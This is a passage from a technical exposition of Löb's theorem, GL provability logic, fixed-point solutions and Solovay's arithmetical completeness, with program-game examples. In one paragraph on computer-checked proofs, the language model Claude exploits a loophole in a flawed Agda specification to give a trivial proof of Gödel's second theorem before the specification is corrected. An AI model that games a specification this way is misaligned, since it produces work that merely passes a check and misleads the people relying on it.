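The second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is ⊥. If PA proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥, then it proves the logically equivalent sentence □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. Bailitis credits this derivation to Kreisel. Gödel had noticed part of the connection in 1933. In a passage that Halbach and Visser quote, he wrote that "provable implies true" cannot be a theorem of any system containing arithmetic, because applying it to a contradiction would prove the system's consistency. Löb showed that □A → A is unprovable for every unprovable sentence A.

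Saul Kripke presented the converse derivation in a talk in 1966. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose PA ⊢ □A → A, and let T be PA with the extra axiom ¬A.
2. T proves ¬A, so it also proves ¬□A.
3. Deriving a contradiction from ¬A in PA amounts to proving A. PA can verify this, so it proves that T is consistent if and only if ¬□A.
4. T therefore proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, T is inconsistent, so PA ⊢ A.

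This derivation applies Gödel's theorem to T, so the theorem for PA alone would not be enough. It also gives another explanation of why PA fails to prove □A → A when A is unprovable. In that case T is consistent and cannot prove its own consistency, so T + □A is also consistent. Since T + □A contains PA and proves both "A is provable" and ¬A, PA cannot prove □A → A.

Robert Jeroslow proved a version of Gödel's second theorem for the consistency statement "no sentence is both provable and refutable" without using D2. Bailitis notes that, according to Jeroslow, this approach is too weak to give Löb's theorem.

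### Proving the theorem inside PA

PA also proves the formalized version of Löb's theorem:

PA ⊢ □(□A → A) → □A.

Lines 1 to 7 did not use the hypothesis, so we can continue from them. Bailitis gives the following argument, which he takes from Halbach and Graham Leigh.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | (□A → A) → (□L → A) | from 7 |
| 14 | (□A → A) → L | from 1 and 13 |
| 15 | □((□A → A) → L) | D1 applied to 14 |
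| 16 | □(□A → A) → □L | from 15 by D2 |
| 17 | □(□A → A) → □A | from 7 and 16 |

If A is ⊥, line 17 becomes □¬□⊥ → □⊥. PA therefore proves Gödel's second theorem about itself, that if it proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. In Boolos's (1994) everyday terms, it can be proved that if there is a proof that "two plus two is five" has no proof, then there is a proof that two plus two is five.

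Halbach and Visser give a second derivation, which uses Löb's theorem. Let F be the sentence □(□A → A) → □A. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show PA ⊢ □F → F, so we assume □F and □(□A → A) and derive □A. By D3, the second assumption gives □□(□A → A). Applying D2 to this and □F gives □□A. Applying D2 to □□A and □(□A → A) gives □A. In general, Löb's theorem lets us assume that a sentence is provable when we are trying to prove it in PA.

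The formalized version implies the original theorem. If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ □(□A → A) by D1, so PA ⊢ □A by the formalized version, and PA ⊢ A by modus ponens with the hypothesis.

Dick de Jongh found that the formalized version also implies D3, given D1 and D2. Let B be the sentence A ∧ □A.

1. Since B implies A, D1 and D2 give PA ⊢ □B → □A.
2. Therefore PA ⊢ A → (□B → B). Given A, the assumption □B yields □A, and A and □A together are B.
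3. Applying D1 and D2 to this gives PA ⊢ □A → □(□B → B).
4. The formalized version for B gives PA ⊢ □(□B → B) → □B, so PA ⊢ □A → □B.
5. Since B implies □A, D1 and D2 give PA ⊢ □B → □□A.
6. Steps 4 and 5 give PA ⊢ □A → □□A, which is D3.

For a formula that satisfies D1 and D2, the formalized version therefore holds exactly when D3 does, so the modal logic GL does not need D3 as a separate axiom. Weakening D3 weakens the formalized version too. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* cites a result of Kurahashi's that covers such cases. For example, if a formula satisfies D2 and we replace D3 with □A → □□□A, the new condition is equivalent to □(□□A → A) → □A.

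According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Smiley was the first to state the formalized version of Löb's theorem as a modal principle, in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics that did not discuss arithmetic. Bailitis reports that the idea came up in discussions with Kripke and that Smiley stated it without a proof.

### Three common misreadings

A common mistake is to treat □A → A as provable because it is true. If PA is sound, □A → A is true for every A, and anyone who concludes that PA proves all these sentences can use Löb's theorem to "prove" anything. People make the same mistake when they write the theorem as the single implication (□A → A) → A. If A is false and unprovable, □A → A is true, so the whole implication is false. For A = ⊥, the implication is logically equivalent to □⊥, so if PA proved it, PA would prove its own inconsistency. The correct formalized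 version is □(□A → A) → □A. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, a proof in drawings, comes with a recommendation to distinguish a sentence from its truth, its quotation, a proof of it, and a proof that the quoted sentence is provable.

Löb's theorem does not show that believing a claim can make it true, even in versions that are not about provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the theorem also holds when □ stands for knowledge, if knowledge satisfies the corresponding conditions. Suppose a patient believes "if I believe this pill will cure me, it will". If the patient's beliefs satisfy the conditions, the formalized version implies that the patient believes the pill will work. It does not imply that the pill will work, which depends on whether the original belief was correct. Similarly, nobody can use Löb's theorem to prove 2 + 2 = 5, because PA, if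 consistent, does not prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5".

The argument also requires a sentence like L. The modal logic S4, which philosophers often use to model knowledge, has counterparts of D1, D2 and D3 and includes □A → A for every A. It is still consistent because it does not guarantee that L exists.

People also apply Löb's theorem to formulas that fail one of its conditions. In each of the following three cases, the system proves "if ⊥ is provable then ⊥", with the formula standing in for "is provable", but does not prove ⊥. The proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at a different line in each case.

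- **"x is provable and x is not ⊥".** This formula fails D2, and line 5 fails. PA proves that the formula does not hold of ⊥, so line 5 would require PA to prove that L is unprovable, and L is equivalent to Gödel's sentence here.
- **Feferman provability.** It satisfies D1 and D2, so lines 1 to 5 hold. Line 6 fails because it requires D3.
- **Provability in PA, with PA+1 as the system that proves things.** PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it has line 8 for A = ⊥, and it proves lines 9 and 10. Line 11 does not follow, because D1 would require a proof of L in PA, and the proof of L used the extra axiom.

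The last case matters for agents that reason about a system weaker than their own. PA+1 can prove that PA never proves ⊥, and Löb's theorem does not prevent this because □ means provability in PA rather than in PA+1.

An exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* is to verify the three conditions for the formula "x codes a sentence". Like x = x, this formula satisfies all three without expressing provability. For this formula, Gödel's second theorem becomes the unremarkable fact that a consistent PA does not prove that ⊥ is not a sentence.

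### Proofs checked by computer

A computer can easily check the twelve lines once the conditions are given. Most of the work is in building a real provability formula and proving that it satisfies D1, D2 and D3, of which D3 is by far the hardest. In 2016, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein checked a version of Löb's theorem in the proof assistant Agda, a program that verifies formal proofs. Their version was about formal type theories, the kind of system Agda is based on, and it assumed that the theory could already quote its own expressions.

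Bailitis checked the theorem at Saarland University using the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. His main proof assumes that some formula satisfies D1, D2 and D3. To prove the diagonal lemma, he also assumes a form of Church's thesis, the axiom that every function on the natural numbers is represented by some formula in a weak fragment of PA. This axiom makes sense in Coq's constructive logic, where one can consistently assume that all functions are computable. The axiom also yields a formula that holds of exactly the provable sentences, but Löb's theorem can fail for such a formula, as it does for "x is provable and x is not ⊥".

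Bailitis then extended arithmetic with symbols for operations on lists, so he could define proofs directly as lists of formulas. He verified D1 and D2 for the resulting provability formula but left D3 open. Even D2 needed dozens of small lemmas about numbers and lists. In June 2025, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster still listed D3 as future work in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*.

D3 is difficult because the usual proof establishes the more general result that PA proves A → □A whenever A states that some number passes a mechanical check. The proof is by induction on the structure of A, whose parts contain free variables. The provability formula then has to refer to the sentence obtained by replacing each variable with the numeral for its value, and PA has to prove facts about these substitutions. Lawrence Paulson, who worked through the details in the proof assistant Isabelle,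 described one crucial part of Boolos's textbook treatment as "quite wrong".

Paulson had proved all three conditions while verifying Gödel's theorems for a theory of finite sets that is equivalent in strength to PA. *Löb's Theorem* (Bailitis 2024) builds on Paulson's formula to prove Löb's theorem in just over 100 lines of code. The proof leaves no condition unproved, but it concerns finite sets instead of numbers.

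Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, completed the proof for arithmetic itself in the proof assistant Lean. They derived both versions of Löb's theorem from D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma, then proved all of these for the standard provability formula. The result applies to PA and to any other theory that has a mechanically recognizable set of axioms and includes IΣ₁. IΣ₁ is a fragment of PA that allows induction only for formulas of the form "some number passes this mechanical check", so Löb's theorem does not need PA's full induction. To avoid long formal derivations inside arithmetic, they reasoned about an arbitrary model of IΣ₁ and then used the completeness theorem for first-order logic, by which whatever holds in all models of a theory is provable in it.

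A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but not that the statement has the intended meaning. In *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, Coquand (2026) had the language model Claude write a proof of Gödel's second theorem in Agda, using a function that lists the codes of provable formulas. The specification initially required every provable formula to appear on the list, but did not require every formula on the list to be provable. This allowed Claude to give a trivial proof. If the list may include 0 = 1, for instance, then a system that proves "0 = 1 is not on the list" immediately contradicts itself, for reasons unrelated to Gödel's argument. Coquand noticed the problem and had the specification corrected. Claude then produced a genuine proof of about 50,000 lines with no unproved assumptions.

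## Calculating with provability: the Gödel–Löb modal logic

The proof of Löb's theorem uses only the three derivability conditions on the formula Prov and the existence of one self-referential sentence. Gödel–Löb logic, or GL, keeps the rules for provability, written □, and drops the numbers, codes and quantifiers. Its formulas are built from □, ⊥, the usual connectives and letters such as p and q, which stand for arbitrary sentences. A program can decide whether GL proves a given formula, although no program can do the same for PA.

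### Axioms, rules and a missing principle

GL has three kinds of axioms:

- all propositional tautologies, including those with boxed parts, such as □p ∨ ¬□p
- the distribution axiom, □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A

It also has two rules, modus ponens and necessitation. Necessitation lets us infer □A once we have proved A. Like D1, it applies only to theorems.

Distribution is D2, and Löb's axiom is the formalized version of Löb's theorem, which Smiley had stated as a modal principle in the 1963 paper on ethics. D3 is missing from the list because de Jongh's argument derives □A → □□A from the other axioms. Saitou and Noguchi still add it as an axiom in their Lean version because they found the formal derivation a tedious puzzle. Japaridze and de Jongh call the system L in *The Logic of Provability* (1998), and other authors call it G, KW, K4W or PrL.

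The schema □A → A is also missing, but GL could not include it. If we added it, we could derive a contradiction in four steps:

1. □⊥ → ⊥, by the new schema.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), by necessitation.
3. □⊥, by Löb's axiom and modus ponens.
4. ⊥, from 1 and 3.

A consistent logic with distribution and necessitation therefore cannot have both Löb's axiom and □A → A. S4, for example, has □A → A and so lacks Löb's axiom.

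Some theorems of GL look absurd if we read □ as "necessarily". Let ◇A abbreviate ¬□¬A, which means that A is consistent with PA. For any A and B, GL proves □◇A → □B, so if PA proves that any particular sentence is consistent with PA, then PA proves every sentence. The proof starts from the fact that a contradiction implies ¬A. Hence □⊥ implies □¬A, and therefore ◇A implies ¬□⊥. So □◇A implies □¬□⊥, which implies □⊥ by Löb's axiom, and □⊥ implies □B.

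### Worlds and what they see

Deriving formulas from the axioms is slow. In *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022) used the proof assistant HOL Light to prove about 120 lemmas inside the axiom system, and its automation did not help with some of them. Reasoning about possible-worlds models is usually easier.

A model consists of a nonempty set of worlds, a relation that determines which worlds each world "sees", and a choice of true or false for each letter at each world. The connectives work as usual within a world, and □A is true at w if A is true at every world that w sees. The worlds and the relation, without the truth values, form a frame. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every world, whatever truth values we choose for the letters.

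An end world is a world that sees no worlds. Every formula □A is true there, including □⊥, because it sees no world where A could fail. If p is false at an end world, □p → p is false there too. At any world that sees at least one world, □⊥ is false, so □⊥ is true at exactly the end worlds.

Löb's axiom is valid on a frame if and only if the frame's accessibility relation R is transitive and has no infinite ascending chain. Transitivity means that if w R x and x R y, then w R y. An infinite ascending chain is an endless sequence w₀ R w₁ R w₂ R …, in which worlds may repeat. No world can therefore be accessible from itself, since repeating that world would give such a chain.

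To show that the conditions are sufficient, suppose a frame meets them but some world w makes □(□p → p) true and □p false. Then w sees worlds where p is false. At least one of these, x, sees none of them, because otherwise we could keep moving from one to another and build an infinite chain, which the conditions rule out. By transitivity, w sees every world that x sees, so p is true at all of those worlds and □p is true at x. Since w sees x, □p → p is also true at x. So p is true at x, contradicting the choice of x.

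To show that they are necessary, we choose truth values that make the axiom fail when either condition fails.

- **No transitivity.** Suppose w sees x and x sees y, but w does not see y. Let p be false at x and y and true everywhere else. At x, □p is false because x sees y, so □p → p is true. At every other world that w sees, p is true, and so is the implication. Hence □(□p → p) is true at w, but □p is false there because w sees x.
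- **An infinite chain.** Let p be false at the worlds of the chain and true everywhere else. Each world in the chain sees the next one, where p is false, so □p is false and □p → p is true. The implication is also true outside the chain. Hence □(□p → p) is true at w₀, but □p is false there because w₀ sees w₁.

Maggesi and Perini Brogi checked this equivalence in HOL Light. They note that no first-order formula about the relation expresses the condition on infinite chains, whereas a single modal axiom captures both conditions together. In a finite transitive frame, the condition on chains means that no world is related to itself, because a long enough chain must repeat some world, which by transitivity is then related to itself.

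The other axioms are valid on every frame and the rules preserve validity, so the theorems of GL are valid on every frame of this kind. One countermodel is therefore enough to show that GL does not prove a formula. Take the formula

□(□p ∨ □¬p) → (□p ∨ □¬p),

which states that if PA proves that it settles p, then PA settles p. Let w see two end worlds, one where p is true and one where p is false. Both □p and □¬p are true at each end world, so the left side is true at w. But w sees a world where p is false and a world where p is true, so neither □p nor □¬p is true at w.

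### Why the models are enough

Conversely, if GL does not prove a formula, some model refutes it. Krister Segerberg proved this in 1971 without knowing that the logic was connected to arithmetic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and de Jongh and Kripke proved it independently. Segerberg showed that the model can always be a finite tree, where each world sees exactly the worlds reachable from it by moving away from the root. Pakhomov (2026), in *Infinitary provability logic*, states the result for finite strict partial orders, which are finite frames whose relation is transitive and where no world sees itself.

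For most modal logics, the standard proof of completeness builds one large model out of infinite sets of formulas. This fails for GL. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the following infinite set as an example:

◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), □(p₂ → ◇p₃), …

Every finite subset of this set is true at some world of a finite model. For the whole set to be true at a world, that world would have to see a p₀-world, which sees a p₁-world, and so on forever, and frames for GL do not allow such infinite chains. GL still derives no contradiction from the set, because a derivation would use only finitely many of its members.

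Japaridze and de Jongh avoid the problem by building the model from a finite list of formulas. Suppose GL does not prove A. The list contains the subformulas of A and their negations. The worlds are the maximal consistent subsets of the list, meaning that GL derives no contradiction from them but would derive one if we added any other formula on the list. World w sees world w′ if two things hold:

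- for every □D in w, both □D and D are in w′
- some □C is in w′ but not in w

This relation is transitive, and no world sees itself. By induction on length, a formula on the list is true at a world exactly when it belongs to that world. The induction uses Löb's axiom when □C is on the list but not in w, and we need a world that w sees where C is false. Let X consist of □C, ¬C, and both D and □D for every □D in w. If X were inconsistent, GL would derive □C → C from the formulas D and □D. It would then derive □(□C → C) from the formulas □D alone, and □C by Löb's axiom, so □C would belong to w. So X is consistent, and we can extend it to a world. That world contains □C, which is not in w, so w sees it. Finally, since GL does not prove A, some world contains ¬A, and A is false there.

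The result becomes a tree if we start at a world where A is false and treat each path from it as a separate world. Saitou and Noguchi checked in Lean that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at the roots of all such finite trees.

### Deciding whether GL proves a formula

The construction also limits how far we have to search. If one world is accessible from another, it contains all the boxed formulas of the first and at least one more. So if A has k boxed subformulas, no chain in the model has more than k + 1 worlds. The whole model can still be large, with up to 2ⁿ worlds for a formula of length n.

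A program can therefore search for a countermodel one branch at a time, erasing each branch before starting the next. The memory this needs grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, so the problem is in the complexity class PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-complete, meaning that every other problem in PSPACE reduces to it efficiently. The same is true of many other modal logics, including K (GL without Löb's axiom) and S4. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete problem. *A primer on provability logic*, written for alignment researchers, says that this sounds bad but suggests that it may not matter for short formulas. Barasz and colleagues checked the results in their paper with a program that works out what two agents do against each other.

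*A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) gave the first computer-checked completeness proof for GL, and Maggesi and Perini Brogi then added a theorem prover. To make □A false at a world, the prover adds a new world where A is false and □A is true. This is the step in the frame proof where we chose a world that sees no further counterexample. If every attempt to build a countermodel ends in a contradiction, the prover returns a HOL Light theorem stating that GL proves the formula. Otherwise it prints the information needed to construct a countermodel.

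The prover took about 3.5 seconds to prove 56 lemmas that the researchers had previously derived from the axioms. It also proved

□(p ↔ ¬□p) ∧ ¬□□⊥ → ¬□p ∧ ¬□¬p,

which states that if PA does not prove its own inconsistency, then it neither proves nor refutes Gödel's sentence. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) extends the approach to the modal logics K4 and T.

The HOL Light prover can use exponential memory, though its designers said a PSPACE version would be ideal. *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (Lyon and Taher, 2026) gives a PSPACE algorithm for closely related proof systems. The algorithm keeps only one branch of the proof and one branch of the possible countermodel in memory at a time. It returns only yes or no, rather than a countermodel, because a countermodel can be exponentially large.

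Lean verifies that Saitou and Noguchi's search always terminates, but the search cannot run as an automatic tool inside Lean. The HOL Light version can run as one inside HOL Light, but the proof that it terminates was done outside the software.

### Letterless formulas: a truth table by levels

Many questions about agents lead to formulas with no letters, such as ¬□⊥ → □⊥. A much faster method works for these. The level of a world is the number of steps in the longest chain that starts from it, so end worlds have level 0. A world at level n sees worlds at every lower level, because its longest chain passes through all of them and the relation is transitive. It sees no world at level n or higher, since its longest chain would then have more than n steps.

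A formula with no letters has the same truth value at any two worlds on the same level. For such formulas, we can therefore replace all finite models with a single sequence of worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which each world sees all the lower-numbered ones. GL proves a letterless formula exactly when it is true at every world in this sequence.

We fill in the table from level 0 upward, using the rule that □A is true at a level exactly when A is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed formula is true there.

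| Level | □⊥ | □□⊥ | ¬□⊥ | ¬□⊥ → □⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |

The formula □⊥ becomes false at level 1, because level 1 sees level 0, where ⊥ is false. The formula □□⊥ is still true at level 1, which sees only level 0, where □⊥ is true. It becomes false at level 2, which also sees level 1. The last two columns follow from the first by ordinary truth tables. Each column contains "false", so GL proves none of these formulas. The columns for □⊥ and ¬□⊥ → □⊥ are identical, so GL proves them equivalent.

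We can stop as soon as two successive rows agree on every boxed subformula. The two rows then agree on every subformula, since the others are truth-functional combinations of the boxed ones and ⊥. For □B to change from true to false in the next row, B would have to be true in the first of the two matching rows and false in the second, which is impossible because they agree on B. Each boxed column changes at most once, so a formula with k boxed subformulas keeps the same value from level k onward.

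The second incompleteness theorem, written as ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, holds at every level. At level 0, ¬□⊥ is false, so the implication is true. Every higher level sees level 0, so □¬□⊥ is false at those levels and the implication is true.

With n boxes in a row, □ⁿ⊥ is true at levels 0 to n − 1 and false from level n onward. For a letterless sentence A, GL therefore proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → A exactly when A is true from level n onward. Solovay's theorem carries this result over to arithmetic, and PA+n amounts to PA with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, so the table shows which of the theories PA+n prove A. For example, the sentence that FairBot defects against DefectBot is equivalent to ¬□⊥. It is false at level 0 and true from level 1 onward, which matches the earlier finding that PA+1 proves the sentence but PA does not.

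### Solving equations for self-referential sentences

Gödel's, Henkin's and Löb's sentences all solve equations of the form p ↔ A(p) in which p occurs in A only inside boxes. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that every such equation has a solution. More exactly, there is a formula B that does not contain p, has no letters that are not in A, and satisfies

GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B).

The solution is unique up to provable equivalence. Suppose that B and C both solve the equation, and take any finite model of GL. At an end world every boxed formula is true, so A(B) and A(C) have the same truth value there, and therefore so do B and C. Now suppose that B and C agree at every world accessible from a world w. Then the boxed parts of A(B) and A(C) agree at w. Since p occurs in A(p) only inside boxes, A(B) and A(C) agree at w, and so do B and C. By induction back from the end worlds,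 B and C agree everywhere in the model, so GL proves B ↔ C by completeness.

If p is the only letter in the equation, the solution is letterless and we can read it off the ladder. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes this special case, where the solution is always a truth-functional combination of the formulas □ⁿ⊥. The table shows the solution for each equation.

| Level | p ↔ ¬□p | p ↔ □p | p ↔ □¬p |
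|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | true |
| 1 | true | true | false |
| 2 | true | true | false |
| **Solution** | ¬□⊥ | ⊤ | □⊥ |

In the first equation, □p is true at level 0, so p is false there. Level 0 is accessible from every higher level, so □p is false and p is true at those levels. These are also the truth values of ¬□⊥, so any sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The second equation makes p true at every level, as Löb's answer to Henkin's question requires.

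The third equation describes a sentence equivalent to the statement that PA refutes it. At level 0, □¬p is true, so p is true. At every higher level, □¬p is false because level 0 is accessible and p is true there, so p is false. The sentence is therefore equivalent to the statement that PA is inconsistent. If PA is sound, the sentence is false and PA neither proves nor refutes it.

The fourth equation, p ↔ (□p → q), contains a second letter, so the ladder alone does not determine p. We can solve it with the substitution rule that p ↔ □C(p) has the solution □C(⊤). To prove this rule, we need to show that F and □C(F) agree at every world w, where F is □C(⊤).

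- If F is true at w, then by transitivity it is true at every world w sees. Replacing ⊤ with F inside the box makes no difference, so □C(F) is true at w.
- If F is false at w, then w sees a world x where C(⊤) is false, and we can choose x so that it sees no other such world. F is then true at x and at every world x sees, so C(F) agrees with C(⊤) at x. Both are false there, so □C(F) is false at w.

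To apply the rule to the fourth equation, write r for □p. The equation becomes p ↔ (r → q), so r is equivalent to □(r → q). Replacing r on the right with ⊤ gives □(⊤ → q), which is equivalent to □q. Hence r is equivalent to □q, and p is equivalent to □q → q.

The sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem satisfies L ↔ (□L → A), so this solution shows that L is equivalent to □A → A. The theorem assumes that PA proves □A → A, so it in effect assumes that PA proves L.

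When p occurs in several boxes, we can repeat the substitution for each one. Japaridze and de Jongh mention another way to prove that a solution exists, using Beth's definability theorem, which says that if a formula determines the truth value of p, it also yields an explicit definition of p. Saitou and Noguchi checked existence and uniqueness in Lean. Their software can compute a solution from a formal derivation, but the user has to enter the derivation by hand.

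Games between programs usually lead to several equations at once. If p stands for one FairBot's cooperation and q for the other's, the equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. We fill in both columns together, and both are true at every level. The primer gives the general result that when all the letters being solved for occur only inside boxes, the equations have a joint solution, unique up to provable equivalence. One can find it by solving for one letter at a time and substituting into the other equations. The primer adds that uniqueness also holds for sentences of arithmetic. If the sentences describing two programs' actions satisfy the equations in PA, then PA proves them equivalent to the translated solutions, regardless of how the programs are written.

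According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the theorem shows that self-reference is not really necessary here, since an ordinary formula without p can replace the self-referential one. Japaridze and de Jongh call the theorem's meaning negative in an important sense, because applying the diagonal lemma to purely modal formulas yields no sentences with essentially new properties, apart from those that Gödel and Löb needed for their proofs. This is one reason logicians often turn to Rosser's formula for more interesting fixed points.

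### When p occurs outside a box

If p occurs outside a box, an equation can have no solution or many. No formula solves p ↔ ¬p, and every formula solves p ↔ p. A less obvious example is

p ↔ (□p → p).

At level 0, □p is true, so the equation reduces to p ↔ p and allows either value. If we choose "true" at every level, the solution is ⊤. If we choose "false" at level 0, then □p is false at every higher level and p has to be true there, which gives ¬□⊥. Both formulas solve the equation, but GL does not prove them equivalent. The uniqueness proof fails because p also occurs outside a box, so the equation does not fix its value at level 0.

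The diagonal lemma does not help with such equations because it only covers statements that refer to a sentence by its code, as a boxed p does. Expressing an unboxed p this way would require a formula that defines truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

The same problem arises for programs that respond to what their opponent actually does. Barasz and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, which looks for consistent outcomes between strategies that depend on each other's output. In many interesting cases there are several such outcomes or none, so the approach does not give an algorithm. For example, suppose one program copies its opponent's move and the other does the opposite. If p means that the first cooperates and q means that the second does, the equations are p ↔ q and q ↔ ¬p, which contradict each other.

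If both programs respond to proofs instead, the equations become p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p. At level 0 both boxed formulas are true, so p is true and q is false. Every higher level sees level 0, where q is false, so □q and p are false at every higher level. At level 1, □p is still true and q is false, but from level 2 onward □p is false and q is true. The only solution is therefore □⊥ for p and ¬□□⊥ for q. If PA is sound, the copying program defects and the other cooperates.

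## Moving between the modal logic and arithmetic: Solovay's completeness theorem

A calculation in GL ends with a modal formula, such as ¬□□⊥ for the sentence that some program cooperates. To learn anything about PA from the formula, we have to translate it into arithmetic and find out whether PA proves the translation. It is easy to show that PA proves the translation of everything GL proves. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, showing that GL proves every general law of provability that PA can prove.

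### Realizations and arithmetical soundness

A realization is a translation from modal formulas to sentences of arithmetic. We choose any arithmetical sentence p* for each letter p, and three rules fix the rest:

- ⊥* is a contradiction such as ¬(0 = 0).
- (A → B)* is A* → B*, and likewise for the other connectives.
- (□A)* is Prov(⌜A*⌝).

A modal formula usually has many realizations, and PA may prove some but not others. If we choose 0 = 0 for p, then □p → p becomes "if 0 = 0 is provable, then 0 = 0", which PA proves. If we choose Gödel's sentence G, it becomes □G → G, which PA does not prove if PA is consistent. A letterless formula has only one realization, because it has no letters to replace. For instance, ¬□⊥ becomes the statement that PA is consistent.

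Arithmetical soundness is the claim that if GL proves A, then PA proves A* under every realization. We can check this one step of a GL proof at a time. A realization turns a tautology into a tautology, the distribution axiom into an instance of D2, and Löb's axiom into an instance of the formalized version of Löb's theorem. PA is closed under modus ponens, and the necessitation rule corresponds to D1. The argument does not assume that PA is sound or even consistent, and it also works for much weaker theories. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) states that it works for theories as weak as IΔ₀+Ω₁, a fragment of arithmetic that cannot prove that 2ˣ exists for every x.

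Most applications to agents need only this direction. *Solovay's theorems of arithmetical adequacy for GL*, Sevilla Molina's introduction for alignment researchers, gives the example of fixed points, which we can compute in GL and then use as facts about PA.

### What soundness leaves open

Soundness does not rule out further laws of provability that PA proves for all sentences but GL lacks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, researchers wondered from the start whether they needed to add more principles to GL. One candidate is

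□(□p ∨ □¬p) → (□p ∨ □¬p),

which fails in the model with two end worlds, so GL does not prove it. If PA is sound, it settles every sentence that it provably settles, so every instance is true. Perhaps PA could still prove every instance by some argument about numbers that the modal axioms do not capture.

Solovay's first theorem, from *Provability interpretations of modal logic* (1976), states that if PA proves A* under every realization, then GL proves A. Equivalently, if GL does not prove A, some choice of arithmetical sentences for the variables of A makes A* unprovable in PA. A program can therefore decide which modal formulas PA proves under all realizations.

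### A function that moves toward worlds it provably avoids

Suppose GL does not prove A. By the modal completeness theorem, A is false at the root of some finite tree of worlds. Solovay represented this tree in arithmetic by finding one sentence for each world, so that the relations PA proves between the sentences match the relations between the worlds.

Call the root 1 and the other worlds 2, …, n. Add a new world 0 that sees all of them. Now define a function h that moves through the tree as it goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2, … and checks which of them code PA proofs:

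- h(0) = 0.
- If x codes a PA proof of ¬Sᵢ for some world i that h(x) sees, then h(x + 1) = i.
- Otherwise, h(x + 1) = h(x).

Here Sᵢ is the sentence "h eventually reaches i and stays there", so h moves to a world exactly when it finds a proof that it will not stay there.

The definition looks circular because h depends on the sentences Sᵢ, which refer to h. A version of the diagonal lemma for several sentences at once solves this. Given the codes of any n + 1 sentences, we can write a program that searches for proofs of their negations and moves accordingly. The lemma gives sentences S₀, …, Sₙ for which PA proves that each Sᵢ is equivalent to "the program given the codes of S₀, …, Sₙ ends at i".

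Take □p ∨ □¬p as the formula A. It is false at a world 1 that sees two end worlds, 2 and 3, if p is true at 2 and false at 3. In this small tree, we can spell out what each sentence amounts to:

| World | Sees | p | Sᵢ is true exactly if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | not needed | PA proves none of ¬S₁, ¬S₂ and ¬S₃ |
| 1 | 2, 3 | false | PA proves ¬S₁ but neither ¬S₂ nor ¬S₃ |
| 2 | none | true | a proof of ¬S₂ comes before any proof of ¬S₃ |
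| 3 | none | false | a proof of ¬S₃ comes before any proof of ¬S₂ |

The sentences for the two end worlds compare which proof comes first, as Rosser's formula does.

### What PA proves about where the function ends

The rest of the proof uses four facts about these sentences.

1. **PA proves that exactly one of S₀, …, Sₙ is true.** Each move takes h to a world that its current world sees, and a finite tree allows only finitely many such moves, so h must end somewhere. It cannot end at two different worlds.

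2. **If i sees j, then PA ⊢ Sᵢ → ¬□¬Sⱼ.** Suppose h ends at i and ¬Sⱼ has a proof. Adding pointless lines to a proof gives longer proofs of the same sentence, so some proof of ¬Sⱼ has a code larger than the stage at which h settled at i. On reaching that code, h would move to j, which contradicts the assumption that it ends at i.

3. **If i is not 0, then PA ⊢ Sᵢ → □(Sⱼ ∨ Sₖ ∨ …), where j, k, … are the worlds that i sees.** Suppose h ends at i. It started at 0, so it must have moved to i after finding a proof of ¬Sᵢ. PA can also prove that h reaches i, since a finite computation confirms this, and it can prove that h then ends either at i or at a world that i sees. Since PA proves ¬Sᵢ, it proves that h ends at a world that i sees. If i is an end world, the disjunction is empty and counts as ⊥, so PA ⊢ Sᵢ → □⊥.

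4. **If PA is sound, S₀ is true and PA refutes none of S₁, …, Sₙ.** If h ended at some other world i, it would have found a proof of ¬Sᵢ, and PA would have proved a false sentence. So h ends at 0, and since it can never return to a world it has left, it never moves at all. If PA proved ¬Sᵢ for some i other than 0, h would find the proof and leave 0.

We can prove the first three facts in PA, but the fourth relies on the soundness of PA. The function h in fact stays at 0 forever, but PA cannot rule out that h ends at one of the other worlds.

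Henk's *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL* explains where the function does move. A nonstandard model of PA satisfies all of PA's axioms but has extra elements larger than every ordinary number. PA does not refute S₁, so S₁ is true in some model of PA. That model must be nonstandard, and in it h leaves 0 at an extra element that passes the test for coding a proof of ¬S₁. Henk matches the worlds of the tree with such models. One model sees another if the second model, and truth in it, are definable inside the first.

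### Why PA cannot prove the formula

The realization maps each letter p to p*, the disjunction of the sentences Sᵢ for the worlds i of the tree, other than 0, at which p is true. In the example, p* is S₂.

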